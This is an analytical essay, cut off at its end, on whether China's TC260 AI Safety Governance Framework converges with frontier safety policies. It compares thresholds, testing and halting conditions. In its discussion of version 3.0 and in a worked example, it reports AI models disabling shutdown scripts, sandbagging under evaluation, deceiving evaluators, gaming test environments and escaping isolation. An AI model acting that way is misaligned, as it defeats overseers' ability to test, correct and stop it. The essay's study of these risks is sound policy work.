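# Does China's AI Safety Governance Framework Show Convergence with International Frontier Safety Thinking?

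## The Framework, its authors and what convergence would mean

The AI Safety Governance Framework is a Chinese guidance document on the risks of artificial intelligence and how to manage them. National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which writes many of China's technical standards for AI, has published a new version every September since 2024. The committee answers to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the CAC as the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. With each version, TC260 has added material on catastrophic risk, meaning harm on a very large scale, for example from mass-casualty weapons made with AI help or from an AI system that people can no longer stop. Governments and companies outside China have been writing about the same dangers in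 frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, which raises the question of whether Chinese and international thinking are converging.

TC260 released version 1.0 on 9 September 2024, 2.0 on 15 September 2025 and 3.0 on 14 September 2026, each during China's annual Cybersecurity Week. It released version 3.0 at the week's opening ceremony in Jinan, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). Each version has an official English translation.

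The Framework's structure has hardly changed. It lists principles, then classifies risks, and then sets out technical countermeasures, governance measures for companies, regulators and others, and safety guidelines for people who build or use AI. For example, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) lists the risk that unlabelled AI output will mislead users. It then asks developers to label outputs clearly, as a technical measure, and calls for standards and regulations on explicit and implicit labels, as a governance measure.

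The published text of version 1.0 has two types of risk, although some accounts say three. "Inherent" risks come from flaws in models, data and computing systems, and "application" risks arise in use. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a notice from the European standardisation expert posted to China, version 2.0 added "derivative" risks for the wider effects of mass adoption, such as lost jobs and pressure on energy supplies. It also introduced five grades of risk, from low to extremely serious. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps the three types and gives separate headings to AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own with software tools, and to embodied AI, such as robots. A long appendix covers managing agents.

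The Framework is voluntary. Sheehan and Singer compare 2.0 to the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards institute NIST, which is also voluntary. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* translates the CAC's own notice, which describes 2.0 as a "technical document" of the committee. The Framework still carries weight because it comes from the regulator's own standards committee. 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) reproduces a state television interview on 3.0 in which Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, said that the document is not mandatory but that regulators can assess companies against it. TC260 can also turn parts of it into formal standards.

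### Who writes it

The drafters have changed from year to year. According to Geopolitechs, TC260 led the work on version 1.0, with input from across the AI community. CNCERT-CC, the national computer emergency response centre, led version 2.0. It also sits under the CAC and normally handles network attacks and vulnerabilities. Sheehan and Singer found a broad coalition in the acknowledgements of version 2.0, including research laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei.

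新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official notice for 3.0 carried by the state news agency Xinhua, lists a different pair of organisations. Under CAC guidance, TC260 organised the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, the CAC's data and technology support centre, and other institutes and companies to write it. The CAC has two names, one as a state regulator and one as a Communist Party office. Xinhua lists the support centre under the state name, while 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state broadcaster's report, uses the Party name.

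Officials from both bodies explained the new version in that broadcast. Wang Zhiwei, of the support centre, wanted more routine professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak guardrails. Li Yangchun, of the Academy, described a system that combines companies' self-assessment with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. A cybersecurity auditor would find most of this familiar. The institutional background of the people involved is clear enough, but a short television item is weak evidence of the drafters' priorities.

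In March 2026 TC260 set up a dedicated AI Safety Working Group, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the consultancy Concordia AI. The committee's AI work used to belong to a group on emerging technology security that also handled quantum computing. Zhou Bowen, a scientist who directs Shanghai AI Lab, chairs the new group. Three of its four vice-chairs come from cybersecurity or policing bodies: CNCERT-CC, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and a state centre for evaluating the security of information technology. The fourth comes from a think tank under the industry ministry.

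### One word for safety and security

The Framework's Chinese title uses the word *anquan* (安全), which covers both "safety" and "security". English speakers tend to distinguish the two. In AI, "safety" usually suggests harm from accidents or from a system's own behaviour, and "security" suggests protection against attackers. *Anquan* appears twice on the cover of 3.0, translated as "Safety" in the title and as part of "Cybersecurity" in the committee's name.

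Translators have rendered *anquan* in various ways. China Daily (2024) reported the first version as a framework on AI "security". DataGuidance's *China* (2024), a regulatory news item, uses "safety" in the headline and "Security" in the summary for the same document. When Chinese institutions launched an industry pledge in Shanghai in July 2025, the translators used both words. The bilingual text in IT之家's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025) has one *anquan* in the Chinese title and "Security and Safety" in the English one.

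Chinese specialists can still distinguish the two ideas by the word they put before *anquan*. Network *anquan* is cybersecurity, and data *anquan* is data security. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), from CAICT, the think tank under the industry ministry, compares AI *anquan* with both and argues that its risks take more varied forms and are harder to test for.

The double meaning of *anquan* makes the English title weak evidence of convergence. A reader who knows the Western debate associates "AI safety" with engineered pathogens and runaway systems, but the Chinese category is much wider. Under the heading "Inherent safety risks of AI", Framework 3.0 includes the risk that certain countries will use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. No American developer would put that in a safety policy, but it is an ordinary *anquan* problem. The hazard and remedy in a given passage are a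 better guide than the word "safety".

### What frontier safety practice consists of

No single text sets out international frontier safety thinking, but the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 is a convenient starting point. Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union signed it at a summit in Britain. They agreed that the most capable general-purpose models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm through deliberate misuse or unintended problems of control. They named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of particular concern, but promised little beyond cooperating to understand the risks.

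The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, from the Seoul summit of May 2024, were more definite and applied to companies. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, signatories had to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the Paris summit of February 2025. They also agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below them. Sixteen companies signed at first, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and four joined later.

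A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for testing its models for dangerous abilities and acting on the results. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The developer usually starts by picking risk domains, most often biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. For each domain, it sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the policy requires stated safeguards or a halt. One of Anthropic's thresholds, for example, is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

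The developer then needs to test the model hard enough to draw out everything it can do, since weak testing will make it look safer than it is. If the results approach the threshold, the developer has to protect the model's trained parameters against theft and restrict what users can get from it. If those safeguards are not ready, the developer holds the model back. OpenAI requires safeguards before deployment for a "High" capability and during development for a "Critical" one. The last element is accountability, which can mean review by a board or by outside experts.

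Many policies depart from this ideal type. All twelve in METR's comparison include safeguards at deployment and some form of accountability, but only nine have capability thresholds, eight have conditions for halting development, and seven include an intention to draw out a model's full abilities in testing. Cohere, a Canadian developer, concentrates on harms such as malware and discriminatory output, a list that would fit in TC260's risk classification.

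These policies also score poorly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, rates them on four dimensions of risk management, and the median score on each is between 16% and 21%. A composite of the best commitment any company makes on each criterion would score only 54%. The paper also found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification.

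The practice has kept changing in 2026, in more than one direction. Anthropic (2026) rewrote its policy in February after finding its thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not establish that the risk was high either. It also concluded that some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company alone. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It relies partly on non-binding public goals, but the company must now publish regular risk reports, with outside review in some circumstances.

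Google DeepMind has mostly added to its policy. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, extended it to models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down. They also extended safety reviews, previously done only before external launches, to some large internal deployments. An April 2026 update added lower warning levels for less extreme risks.

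Parts of the practice have become law. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and the European Union's code of practice asks its signatories for measurable risk tiers. By late 2026, "international" practice is a mixture of company policy and a few jurisdictions' rules, with no agreement on how firm the commitments should be. Any assessment of China's convergence therefore relies on a standard that is still changing.

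### Five things that could converge

People use "convergence" to mean that China and the frontier developers share a vocabulary, an account of the risks, methods for dealing with them, obligations, or conduct. Agreement on one of these does not guarantee agreement on the next.

Shared vocabulary is the easiest sign of convergence to find, but also the easiest to over-read, because a keyword search counts a phrase as a match even when its meaning differs. In frontier safety work, "loss of control" means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. In the English text of 1.0, the phrase also appears alongside interruptions and degraded performance in a list of ordinary breakdowns in sectors such as finance, energy and traffic. Sheehan and Singer quote a passage of 2.0 on "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.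 That passage is about the spread of weapons know-how, and the AI system may be doing exactly what its user wants.

A shared account of the risks means that both sides believe in the same routes to disaster. There is some evidence of this. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a paper from November 2025, notes that TC260 acknowledges two such routes, AI help with weapons of mass destruction and an AI system that evades its creators' control. The paper's threshold for a catastrophe, which includes damage in the billions of dollars, is also consistent with both California's definition of catastrophic risk and the top tier of China's natural-disaster relief plan. (The Chinese plan was not written for AI, so this is a likeness of scale and no more.)

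Even where TC260 and frontier developers worry about the same weapon, they can manage the risk differently. Frontier developers typically assess what a model can do and attach consequences to the result. TC260's grading method in version 2.0 combines the system's level of intelligence, the setting in which people use it, and the scale of use, so a modest system in a power grid could plausibly receive a higher grade than a much more capable one in a laboratory. Version 1.0 calls for registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities have reached "a certain threshold", which seems closer to frontier practice, but it gives no figure for that threshold.

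Shared methods can exist without shared obligations. In February 2026 CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its AI safety benchmark, all of which Western developers also test for, but a benchmark by itself does not oblige anyone to withhold a model that scores badly. Diplomacy offers a starker example of agreement without obligation. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) recounts Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, when Xi said that AI must stay under human control. The two governments agreed, according to the White House, to hold a dialogue on superintelligence and open a channel for incidents, but neither agreed to slow anything down.

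The Seoul commitments are the obvious example of obligations without conduct, and most of the companies involved are not Chinese. Twenty companies signed, but in December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR counted only twelve with a published policy. Companies can also act before they are obliged to, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind did when they adopted policies broadly similar to Anthropic's within months of its first one in 2023, before any summit had asked them to. A country therefore need not meet these five senses of convergence in a fixed order. A Chinese laboratory could run serious tests for weapons risks while TC260's text remained vague, or the text could become quite exact without any laboratory changing its behaviour.

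Analysts who accept that the Framework's language has changed still disagree about why. Some think the passages on catastrophic risk express real worry among Chinese policymakers and their advisers. Others think these passages mainly serve China's standing and bargaining position abroad. A third group thinks the Framework mainly restates established cybersecurity and content-control priorities in the language of AI safety.

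These explanations can all be partly true, which is one reason the argument is hard to settle. The document's many contributors need not share one motive, and a sentence that an engineer proposed out of concern about risk may be kept because it also appeals to foreign diplomats. Sheehan and Singer's assessment of 2.0 allows for all three explanations. They think the document is aimed mainly at a domestic audience and reflects an attempt to get ahead of large-scale risks. They also see it as a way for China to offer other countries a "Chinese approach", and they expect control of political content to remain a priority in Chinese AI regulation.

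## What the three versions say about catastrophic risk

Analysts are arguing over short passages. In version 1.0, TC260 gave one sentence to the possibility that AI might escape human control and another to weapons of mass destruction and cyber weapons. In version 3.0, TC260 discusses loss of control in the preface, the principles and the risk list, and cites examples of models misbehaving in tests. Where a passage appears can matter as much as its wording, because the Framework sets out separate countermeasures for each class of risk.

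### Version 1.0

The sentence on control comes last in the list of risks, under "ethical risks", after discrimination and changes to traditional views on employment, fertility and education. TC260 warned that AI might in future acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and attempt "to seize control from humans". This went further than the Bletchley Declaration, which mentions unintended problems of control but not AI systems seeking power. Self-awareness is an odd inclusion, though. A laboratory can test whether a model copies itself or acquires computing resources, but there is no accepted test for self-awareness, and a system would not need it to do any of the other things.

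TC260 proposed two technical measures against ethical risks. The first was for developers to filter training data and verify outputs to prevent discrimination. The second was to have "high-efficient emergency management and control measures" in AI systems that serve government departments, critical infrastructure and other key sectors. The second measure could help with a runaway system in a power station, but it applies based on a system's sector rather than its capabilities, so it would not cover a far more capable model in its developer's own data centre. None of the technical measures was specifically for the risk of uncontrollable AI.

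TC260 covered weapons more completely. Under the misuse of "dual-use items and technologies", it warned that AI could make it much easier for people without expert training to develop, obtain and use missiles and nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Frontier developers worry about the same mechanism, and Anthropic's threshold for helping people with basic technical training covers nearly the same group. TC260 included missiles and left out radiological weapons, but this difference is minor. More importantly, it set no level at which the help becomes unacceptable.

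The framework proposes three measures against this risk. Developers should exclude sensitive data about these weapons from training. Providers should limit a service to its intended uses and remove features that people might abuse. They should also get better at tracing how customers use a system, so that nobody can use it to make these weapons.

Excluding the data still works after someone strips a model of its guardrails, so it is especially useful for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. But a model may still be able to work out the missing facts from ordinary chemistry and biology, or look them up with a search tool. Tracing end use works for a hosted service but fails once the model is on someone else's computer. To find out whether these gaps matter, a developer would have to test whether the finished model can help someone build a weapon.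 Version 1.0 calls for "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels", but only in general terms, with no mention of weapons.

TC260 listed cyberattacks twice. It put password cracking, phishing and malicious code among the ordinary hazards of cyberspace, and it put cyber weapons that find and exploit vulnerabilities across many targets alongside nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In both places, a person launches the attack and AI makes it faster or easier. The list has no entry for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors that in turn help build still more capable ones. Self-replication is different because copying a system does not make it more capable.

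### Version 2.0

Jiang (2025) reported in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* that TC260 attributed the second version to AI breakthroughs that had exceeded expectations. The main risks changed little. Geopolitechs still lists AI self-awareness and the spread of knowledge about nuclear and biochemical weapons among them. The remedies changed more. Geopolitechs counts over thirty measures in the safety guidelines alone, and compares version 1.0 to a declaration and version 2.0 to an instruction manual.

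Two of the new remedies directly concern control of AI systems. The technical measures include kill switches, and the research and development guidelines include version rollback, which lets a developer return to an earlier version when a new one goes wrong. Unlike the emergency measures in version 1.0, these remedies apply to the AI system itself, whatever sector it serves. They assume that somebody will notice the problem in time and that the system will stop when someone tries to stop it.

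In version 1.0, the weapons passage emphasized the danger of an amateur becoming more capable with AI's help. Version 2.0 refers to losing control of "knowledge and capabilities", a phrase Sheehan and Singer quote for the Carnegie Endowment, which makes the danger sound more like a leak. A model that recites textbook facts spreads knowledge but may give a would-be attacker little help, while one that works out why an experiment failed could help a great deal without revealing any secrets. The phrase covers both, but a developer mainly concerned about knowledge would probably filter documents, while one mainly concerned about capabilities would have to run tests.

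Version 2.0 also introduced fundamental principles for trustworthy AI, according to the legal scholar Wen Yuheng in an interview published by China Daily. Version 3.0 includes the trustworthy AI principles as its third appendix. TC260 connects "trustworthy" with control, as well as with the fairness or accuracy the word may suggest to an English reader. The heading of one governing principle in Version 3.0 pairs "trustworthy application" with "preventing loss of control."

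### Version 3.0

In the Chinese text of the third version's preface, TC260 writes that AI has already shown a tendency to accelerate its own development, with models learning and optimising on their own and recursively improving themselves. TC260 calls for attention and vigilance over whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed people's ability to foresee and control it.

English accounts can soften this warning. According to the summary printed with Thorbecke's (2026) newspaper column, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, AI "may show a self-accelerating trend", but the Chinese phrase, 已显现出, means "has already shown". TC260 treats the acceleration as a fact and only its consequences as uncertain. However, "attention and vigilance" is a mild response to a process that might escape human control, and the same preface gives at least as much space to the opportunities AI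 brings.

The Framework's most direct reference to catastrophe is in its statement of principles, where TC260 undertakes to "actively study" consensus norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. Studying norms is a much weaker commitment than adopting them. The clause is also part of a very long sentence that makes innovation and development the first priority, and TC260 does not define "catastrophic" there or give examples. Still, the corresponding list of aims in version 1.0 contained no similar commitment.

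There is a smaller change in the first principle, which in Version 1.0 called for timely measures against risks to national security, the public interest and the legitimate rights of individuals. Version 3.0 adds risks to human survival and development. A cybersecurity regulator does not need that phrase to justify rules on data leaks or illegal content, so it is one of the few places where the wording itself points to harm on the largest scale.

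The fifth principle, 1.5, covers human control, which none of the four principles in version 1.0 addressed. TC260 now singles out loss of control over the behaviour of AI agents as a prominent risk, and calls for a system of laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to ensure that AI always remains under human control. "Always" is a high standard, but the principle provides no way to tell whether a particular system meets it.

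The risk list is more concrete. Item 2.1.1(d), on behaviour that departs from expectations, describes a model that breaks rules to complete a task. It may acquire system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, or bypass safety protections. It may even deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

Some of this comes from version 1.0, which already mentioned acquiring outside resources but explained it differently. In 2024 TC260 imagined a future AI that becomes self-aware and seeks power. In 2026 it describes a model that misbehaves because doing so helps it finish its task, which is much closer to how researchers at frontier laboratories explain the same behaviour. TC260 has also moved the problem from future ethical risks to the inherent flaws of models, where it appears a few lines below hallucination. A developer who could dismiss the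 earlier risk as speculation would now have to treat it as an engineering defect.

A box headed "risks of unintended autonomous behaviour" gives three kinds of example. Some models that were told to shut down altered or disabled the shutdown script and carried on with their tasks. Others recognised that they were being evaluated and, to get a better result, lowered their performance or concealed what they had done. Models have also exploited flaws in a test environment to raise their scores, broken out of isolation and intruded into real systems outside. TC260 names no company, but the last example resembles the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That incident is also part of the debate Thorbecke describes.

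TC260 attributes these examples to industry reports, not to its own findings. The box is therefore good evidence that the drafters follow this research and take it seriously enough to include it in an official document, but much weaker evidence that anyone in China has checked whether Chinese models do the same things.

The shutdown example also undermines one of the remedies in version 2.0, the kill switch, which is little use against a model that can disable it. TC260 seems to recognise this, because it concludes in the box that such behaviour challenges people's ability to control or interrupt a system and to evaluate its safety reliably.

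Version 3.0 still covers cyberattacks by people and adds attacks that an AI agent starts on its own. According to TC260, people can now launch complex attacks by giving instructions in ordinary language, and can even build and spread autonomous cyber weapons. Defences built on fixed rules and known samples of malicious code may fail against attacks that adapt. TC260 also describes an agent that, while pursuing a legitimate task, oversteps its rules, forms the intention to attack by itself and carries out the attack. It warns that in serious cases this could cause a widespread incident with no advance signs.

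TC260 explains in a second box how this could happen. Models have become much better at reasoning about code and planning over long periods, and people give agents access to networks, programs and files. If behavioural limits, isolation and live monitoring are all too weak, a model's faulty reasoning can lead directly to real actions. TC260 adds that advanced models in research and testing have repeatedly completed multi-step simulated attacks, broken out of their test environments and connected to outside networks.

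As in version 1.0, some mentions of control refer to ordinary breakdowns. In its discussion of embodied AI, TC260 warns that a single machine going out of control could disrupt a fleet of warehouse robots or vehicles. It uses the same Chinese word, *shikong* (失控), as in principle 1.5. This would be a serious industrial accident, but a broken sensor in one robot could cause it.

### The text beside developers' policies

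TC260's wording is better compared with the policies developers have published than with an ideal frontier safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* examines those policies in the most detail. Researchers at SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies' risk management, scored twelve of them on 65 weighted criteria, and gave supporting quotations, reasoning and suggestions for improvement with each score. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

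The best available practice was much further ahead in governance than in the analysis of risk:

| Part of the assessment | What a policy should contain | Median | Best commitments combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Known risks, a search for unknown ones, and an account of how each leads to harm | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | The most risk the company will accept, with measurable thresholds | 17% | 39% |
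| Risk treatment | Security for the model, safeguards in use, and evidence that they work | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who checks the decision, and what the public learns | 20% | 75% |

The criteria behind these scores come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their practices, and the researchers accept that low scores may be natural in so young a field. They derived the criteria using a risk-management scheme that one of them, Siméon Campos, had helped to write, so a company with a different philosophy might dispute its score. They checked whether a commitment was present without judging its quality, and they acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement and that companies may not do what they promise in their documents. The scores predate Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026.

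The study did not grade TC260's Framework, and grading it by the same criteria would be unfair. A company's policy sets out what one firm will do with its own models, while TC260 writes for developers, deployers and ordinary users. TC260 could not name the executive who decides whether to release a particular model, but it could ask every developer to name one. It is therefore more useful to check whether TC260 asks developers, in the Framework, for what a good company policy would contain.

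TC260 and the developers describe many of the same risks, including weapons, cyberattacks and systems that evade human control. Version 3.0 also warns about recursive self-improvement, which is similar to the developers' concern about automated AI research. TC260 covers a much wider range of lesser harms as well, and this breadth is an advantage in one respect. Most of the twelve companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody has yet identified, because their policies concentrate on categories fixed in advance. TC260 at least revises its list every year, although it added its entries on deception and shutdown after the industry had reported on those risks.

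The gap is wider on thresholds. In the scheme that the SaferAI researchers used, a company first states how much risk it will accept. It then chooses a measurable sign of danger, such as a score on a test of biological knowledge, and a measurable standard that its safeguards must meet if the model reaches that score. Outsiders can then check whether the company has met its commitment.

TC260's approach is broadly similar. Principle 1.2 of version 3.0 keeps version 2.0's grade, which is based on setting, intelligence and scale of use, and says that measures should match it. But a grade that combines three factors is harder to check than a single dangerous ability, because two honest assessors could weigh setting and intelligence differently and reach different grades.

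The developers are less precise than their own method suggests. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and their thresholds often rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable criteria. Some measure their risk relative to competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards together. The format of these frameworks is now common enough to copy, and METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) provides a free template for a hypothetical developer, based mainly on the European Union's code of practice. The difficult part is setting binding numerical limits within that format.

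The two approaches to testing differ mainly in what they specify. Developers usually name a dangerous ability and then test for it. Li Yangchun, one of the officials who explained version 3.0 in a broadcast carried by 央广网, described when and how to test: periodic assessments and emergency tests throughout the process, with content and settings that change as the technology does. Changing the tests is sensible because a fixed test soon becomes too easy or too familiar. But a company could follow such a programme faithfully without ever testing whether its model can help someone make a pathogen.

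The clearest difference in kind is perhaps in the conditions for halting. Version 2.0 includes kill switches and rollback to stop or reverse a system that has gone wrong, whereas the halts in a frontier safety framework are meant to come earlier, when a model's abilities have outgrown its safeguards, even if it is behaving well. Principle 1.1 of version 3.0 could in theory support an early halt because it calls for timely measures against risks to human survival, but it does not specify when a developer should stop.

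An early halt matters most for open-weight models. TC260's Version 3.0 notes that people can remove or weaken the safety mechanisms of open models, and that a developer cannot update every copy. Nobody can roll back a model once thousands of people have downloaded it, so the last chance to prevent it from causing a catastrophe is when the developer decides whether to publish it.

Most of the twelve developers qualify their promises to pause development or take other drastic steps with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", and their policies do not make clear who has the final say or a veto. They typically describe open research directions rather than working safeguards for loss of control, where a pause might matter most.

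TC260 does better on outside checks, at least on paper, because Li described third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. Version 3.0 also lists it as a flaw of closed models that outsiders have trouble auditing their safety mechanisms. Among the twelve developers, the median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven scored zero on involving even internal auditors.

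This comparison is complicated because TC260's checks are voluntary, while California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own published framework. It is legally unclear what would count as a violation. The threat of fines also gives developers some reason to promise less in their frameworks.

### A model that hides its abilities

The differences between the three versions are easier to see in an example. Suppose a developer tests whether a new model can help with biological weapons, and the model scores poorly. The testers then notice that it does much better on similar questions when nothing suggests a test, which researchers call sandbagging. The low score is now almost worthless as evidence that the model lacks the ability, and the developer has to decide what to do with the model.

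A developer who follows version 3.0 would recognise the problem at once, because item 2.1.1(d) covers models that hide their real abilities, which is almost exactly the behaviour described in the box. Version 3.0 classes this as an inherent risk of the model, so the developer would have to take it seriously even though no user has asked for a weapon and no harm has occurred. The closest entry in version 1.0 was the sentence on uncontrollable AI, which would have been little help.

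The next step is to grade the risk, which is difficult under the Framework's method. The model is unreleased, so it has no users and perhaps no definite setting. The only criterion left is its level of intelligence, which the model has been hiding. A cautious assessor would assume the worst and give a high grade, but a less cautious one could use the recorded scores and give a low one, and principle 1.2 would not obviously rule that out.

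Version 2.0 offers rollback, so the developer could return to an earlier version of the model that did not hide anything, if one exists. A kill switch would not help, because the model is not operating outside the developer's control. The principles in version 3.0 call for monitoring, early warning and timely measures, and the developer's self-assessment should go to a third party and possibly to a regulator. Neither the principles nor item 2.1.1(d) tells the developer to withhold the model until it has a result it can trust. Such an instruction would belong in the operational parts of the document, either the guidelines for developers or the appendix on agents.

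A good frontier safety framework would start from the claim that the developer needs to defend. The SaferAI researchers describe three arguments that a model is safe: it lacks the dangerous ability, safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or it is unlikely to attempt harm. Sandbagging invalidates the first argument, because the evidence for it was the low score. It also badly weakens the third, because the model has just deceived its developers, so they have to rely on the safeguards.

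The developer would therefore have to treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold for biological weapons, and show that its protections were strong enough for such a model. These would include security against theft of the model and limits on what users could get from it, and they would have to work even if the model did not cooperate. If the developer could not show this, it would pause development or deployment until it could.

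That is what the method implies, but a real company might well do less. Its policy may have no explicit rule about a model that hides its abilities, and discretionary language would let it run a few more tests, decide that the problem was minor and release the model. Google DeepMind's 2025 extension of its policy to models that interfere with their operators comes closer than most to covering this case, but sandbagging in a test is not quite the same as resisting a shutdown. In California, a developer that ignored its own published policy would at least risk a fine. Keeping the model inside the company would not exempt it from the requirement to publish a framework, which also covers internal use.

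Both routes leave a good deal of discretion, which in the American case belongs mainly to the company's executives. Chinese regulators could hold more of it than their American counterparts, because they can measure a company against the Framework without waiting for a model to cross a numerical threshold. But they would first have to learn about the problem, and a third party or inspector who ran the same tests as the developer would probably get the same misleading score.

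## The case that the Framework expresses real concern

Hardly anyone who takes TC260's warnings at face value thinks China has put safety ahead of growth. Sheehan and Singer, who make the most careful version of the argument, say that Beijing currently gives development more weight than risk, in both practice and rhetoric. But they think the technical detail in version 2.0 may mean that officials are starting to put "real weight" behind talk of safety that used to be mostly symbolic. This claim is much weaker, and easier to defend, than the claim that Chinese officials fear AI as much as people at frontier laboratories do.

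The argument has four premises. TC260's passages on catastrophic risk have become more specific each year and have kept up with new technical findings. Senior experts helped write them. Party leaders and party journals say similar things elsewhere. If the committee had only wanted to look responsible abroad or relabel old cybersecurity rules, the two sentences on catastrophic risk in version 1.0 would probably have been enough, and it would not have needed to learn how models disable shutdown scripts.

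### Who holds this view

The analysts are well informed, but few are neutral. Concordia AI is a Beijing social enterprise that works to advance AI safety in China, and it co-wrote a risk-management framework for frontier AI with Shanghai AI Lab. Its work is easier if Chinese officials take catastrophic risk seriously, and if foreigners believe they do. To its credit, it also publishes many findings that don't help its cause.

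Sheehan co-directs the Carnegie Endowment's work on Chinese AI, and Singer also convenes unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts. These roles give them access to people who worked on the Framework, but also a professional interest in finding grounds for dialogue. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, wants governments to agree to stop the development of superintelligence, an agreement that would be pointless without China. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements by Chinese officials and scientists as evidence that they want to coordinate.

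These groups also draw on one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent groups would be. MIRI cites a Concordia AI interview and a Carnegie paper, and a Concordia AI manager contributed to another Carnegie paper in 2024.

The Chinese academics have mostly explained the Framework in official commentaries or state media, where they are unlikely to call it window dressing. Tsinghua CISS, a university centre for international security, even sees China and the United States beginning to converge on the importance of AI safety and security. Its evidence on the Chinese side includes recent public remarks by the heads of AI companies. It is also keen for talks between the two governments to succeed.

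### More specific each year

In *AI Safety in China #17*, Concordia AI wrote that version 1.0 gave frontier risks "substantial treatment", although its technical measures mostly did not address them. Ng described the coverage as extensive in *AI Policy in China*, a talk based on Concordia AI's research. In *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a ChinaTalk podcast from May 2026, Sheehan recalled the same text as "super high level" and very light on safety. His description seems more accurate, since TC260 wrote only one sentence on losing control of AI and one on weapons. Concordia AI was perhaps impressed to find such sentences in a Chinese standards document at all. If the coverage started out this thin, its later growth needs more explanation.

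TC260 had, however, raised long-term AI risks before it published the Framework in September 2024. Ng describes a technical document on generative AI services, issued that February, in which the committee suggested that providers pay close attention to models that deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves, and to misuse for cyber, biological or chemical weapons. The document set no concrete tests for any of these risks. In May, TC260's first draft of a national standard based on the document left them out. Most reappeared in the Framework four months later. Deception was missing from version 1.0's sentence on control but had returned by version 3.0.

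This history partly supports the reading that the Framework expresses real concern, because somebody at TC260 was thinking about deceptive models before the Framework existed. But those people seem to have found it easier to get their worries into guidance than into a standard. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* reports that China's first national standards on AI security covered only current harms, even in their final form.

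Sheehan and Singer see a significant change in Version 2.0. They call its passage on weapons perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern AI systems inevitably absorb dual-use knowledge in training. In a passage that Jiang quotes, TC260 explained that models learn from broad datasets that may include the basic science of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that some can also look things up. In the appendix on trustworthy AI, TC260 put human control first and asked that people keep the final decision at critical stages.

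The Framework's material on jobs also grew. Version 1.0 referred vaguely to changing views of employment, while version 2.0 warned that labour was losing value as capital, technology and data took over. But a document revised every year tends to grow. Geopolitechs argues that the CAC maintains its influence through these annual updates, and an agency with that aim needs new material each September.

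Sheehan and Singer also point to the Framework's treatment of open-weight models, which is harder to explain in this way. Chinese developers have released many such models, generally with the government's support, and version 2.0 contained the first authoritative Chinese discussion of their dangers, including a warning that criminals would find it easier to train "malicious models". This subject is awkward for a Chinese regulator's committee to raise, so the warning is better evidence of concern than another paragraph on a danger that everyone already condemns. However, TC260's proposed remedy, stronger assessment of how flaws spread from these models, was thin, and Sheehan and Singer find it unsatisfying.

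By the time of version 3.0, China's AI regulator was raising the same dangers itself. Concordia AI reported on 10 September 2026, four days before TC260 released that version, that the regulator had flagged loss of control and risks from the use of AI in biology. Even sympathetic readers had the summit between Xi and Trump in mind. Gabriel Wagner's brief on version 3.0, published by Concordia AI on 23 September, was presented in its title as an explanation of what the document "tells us before Xi meets Trump".

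### Keeping up with the research

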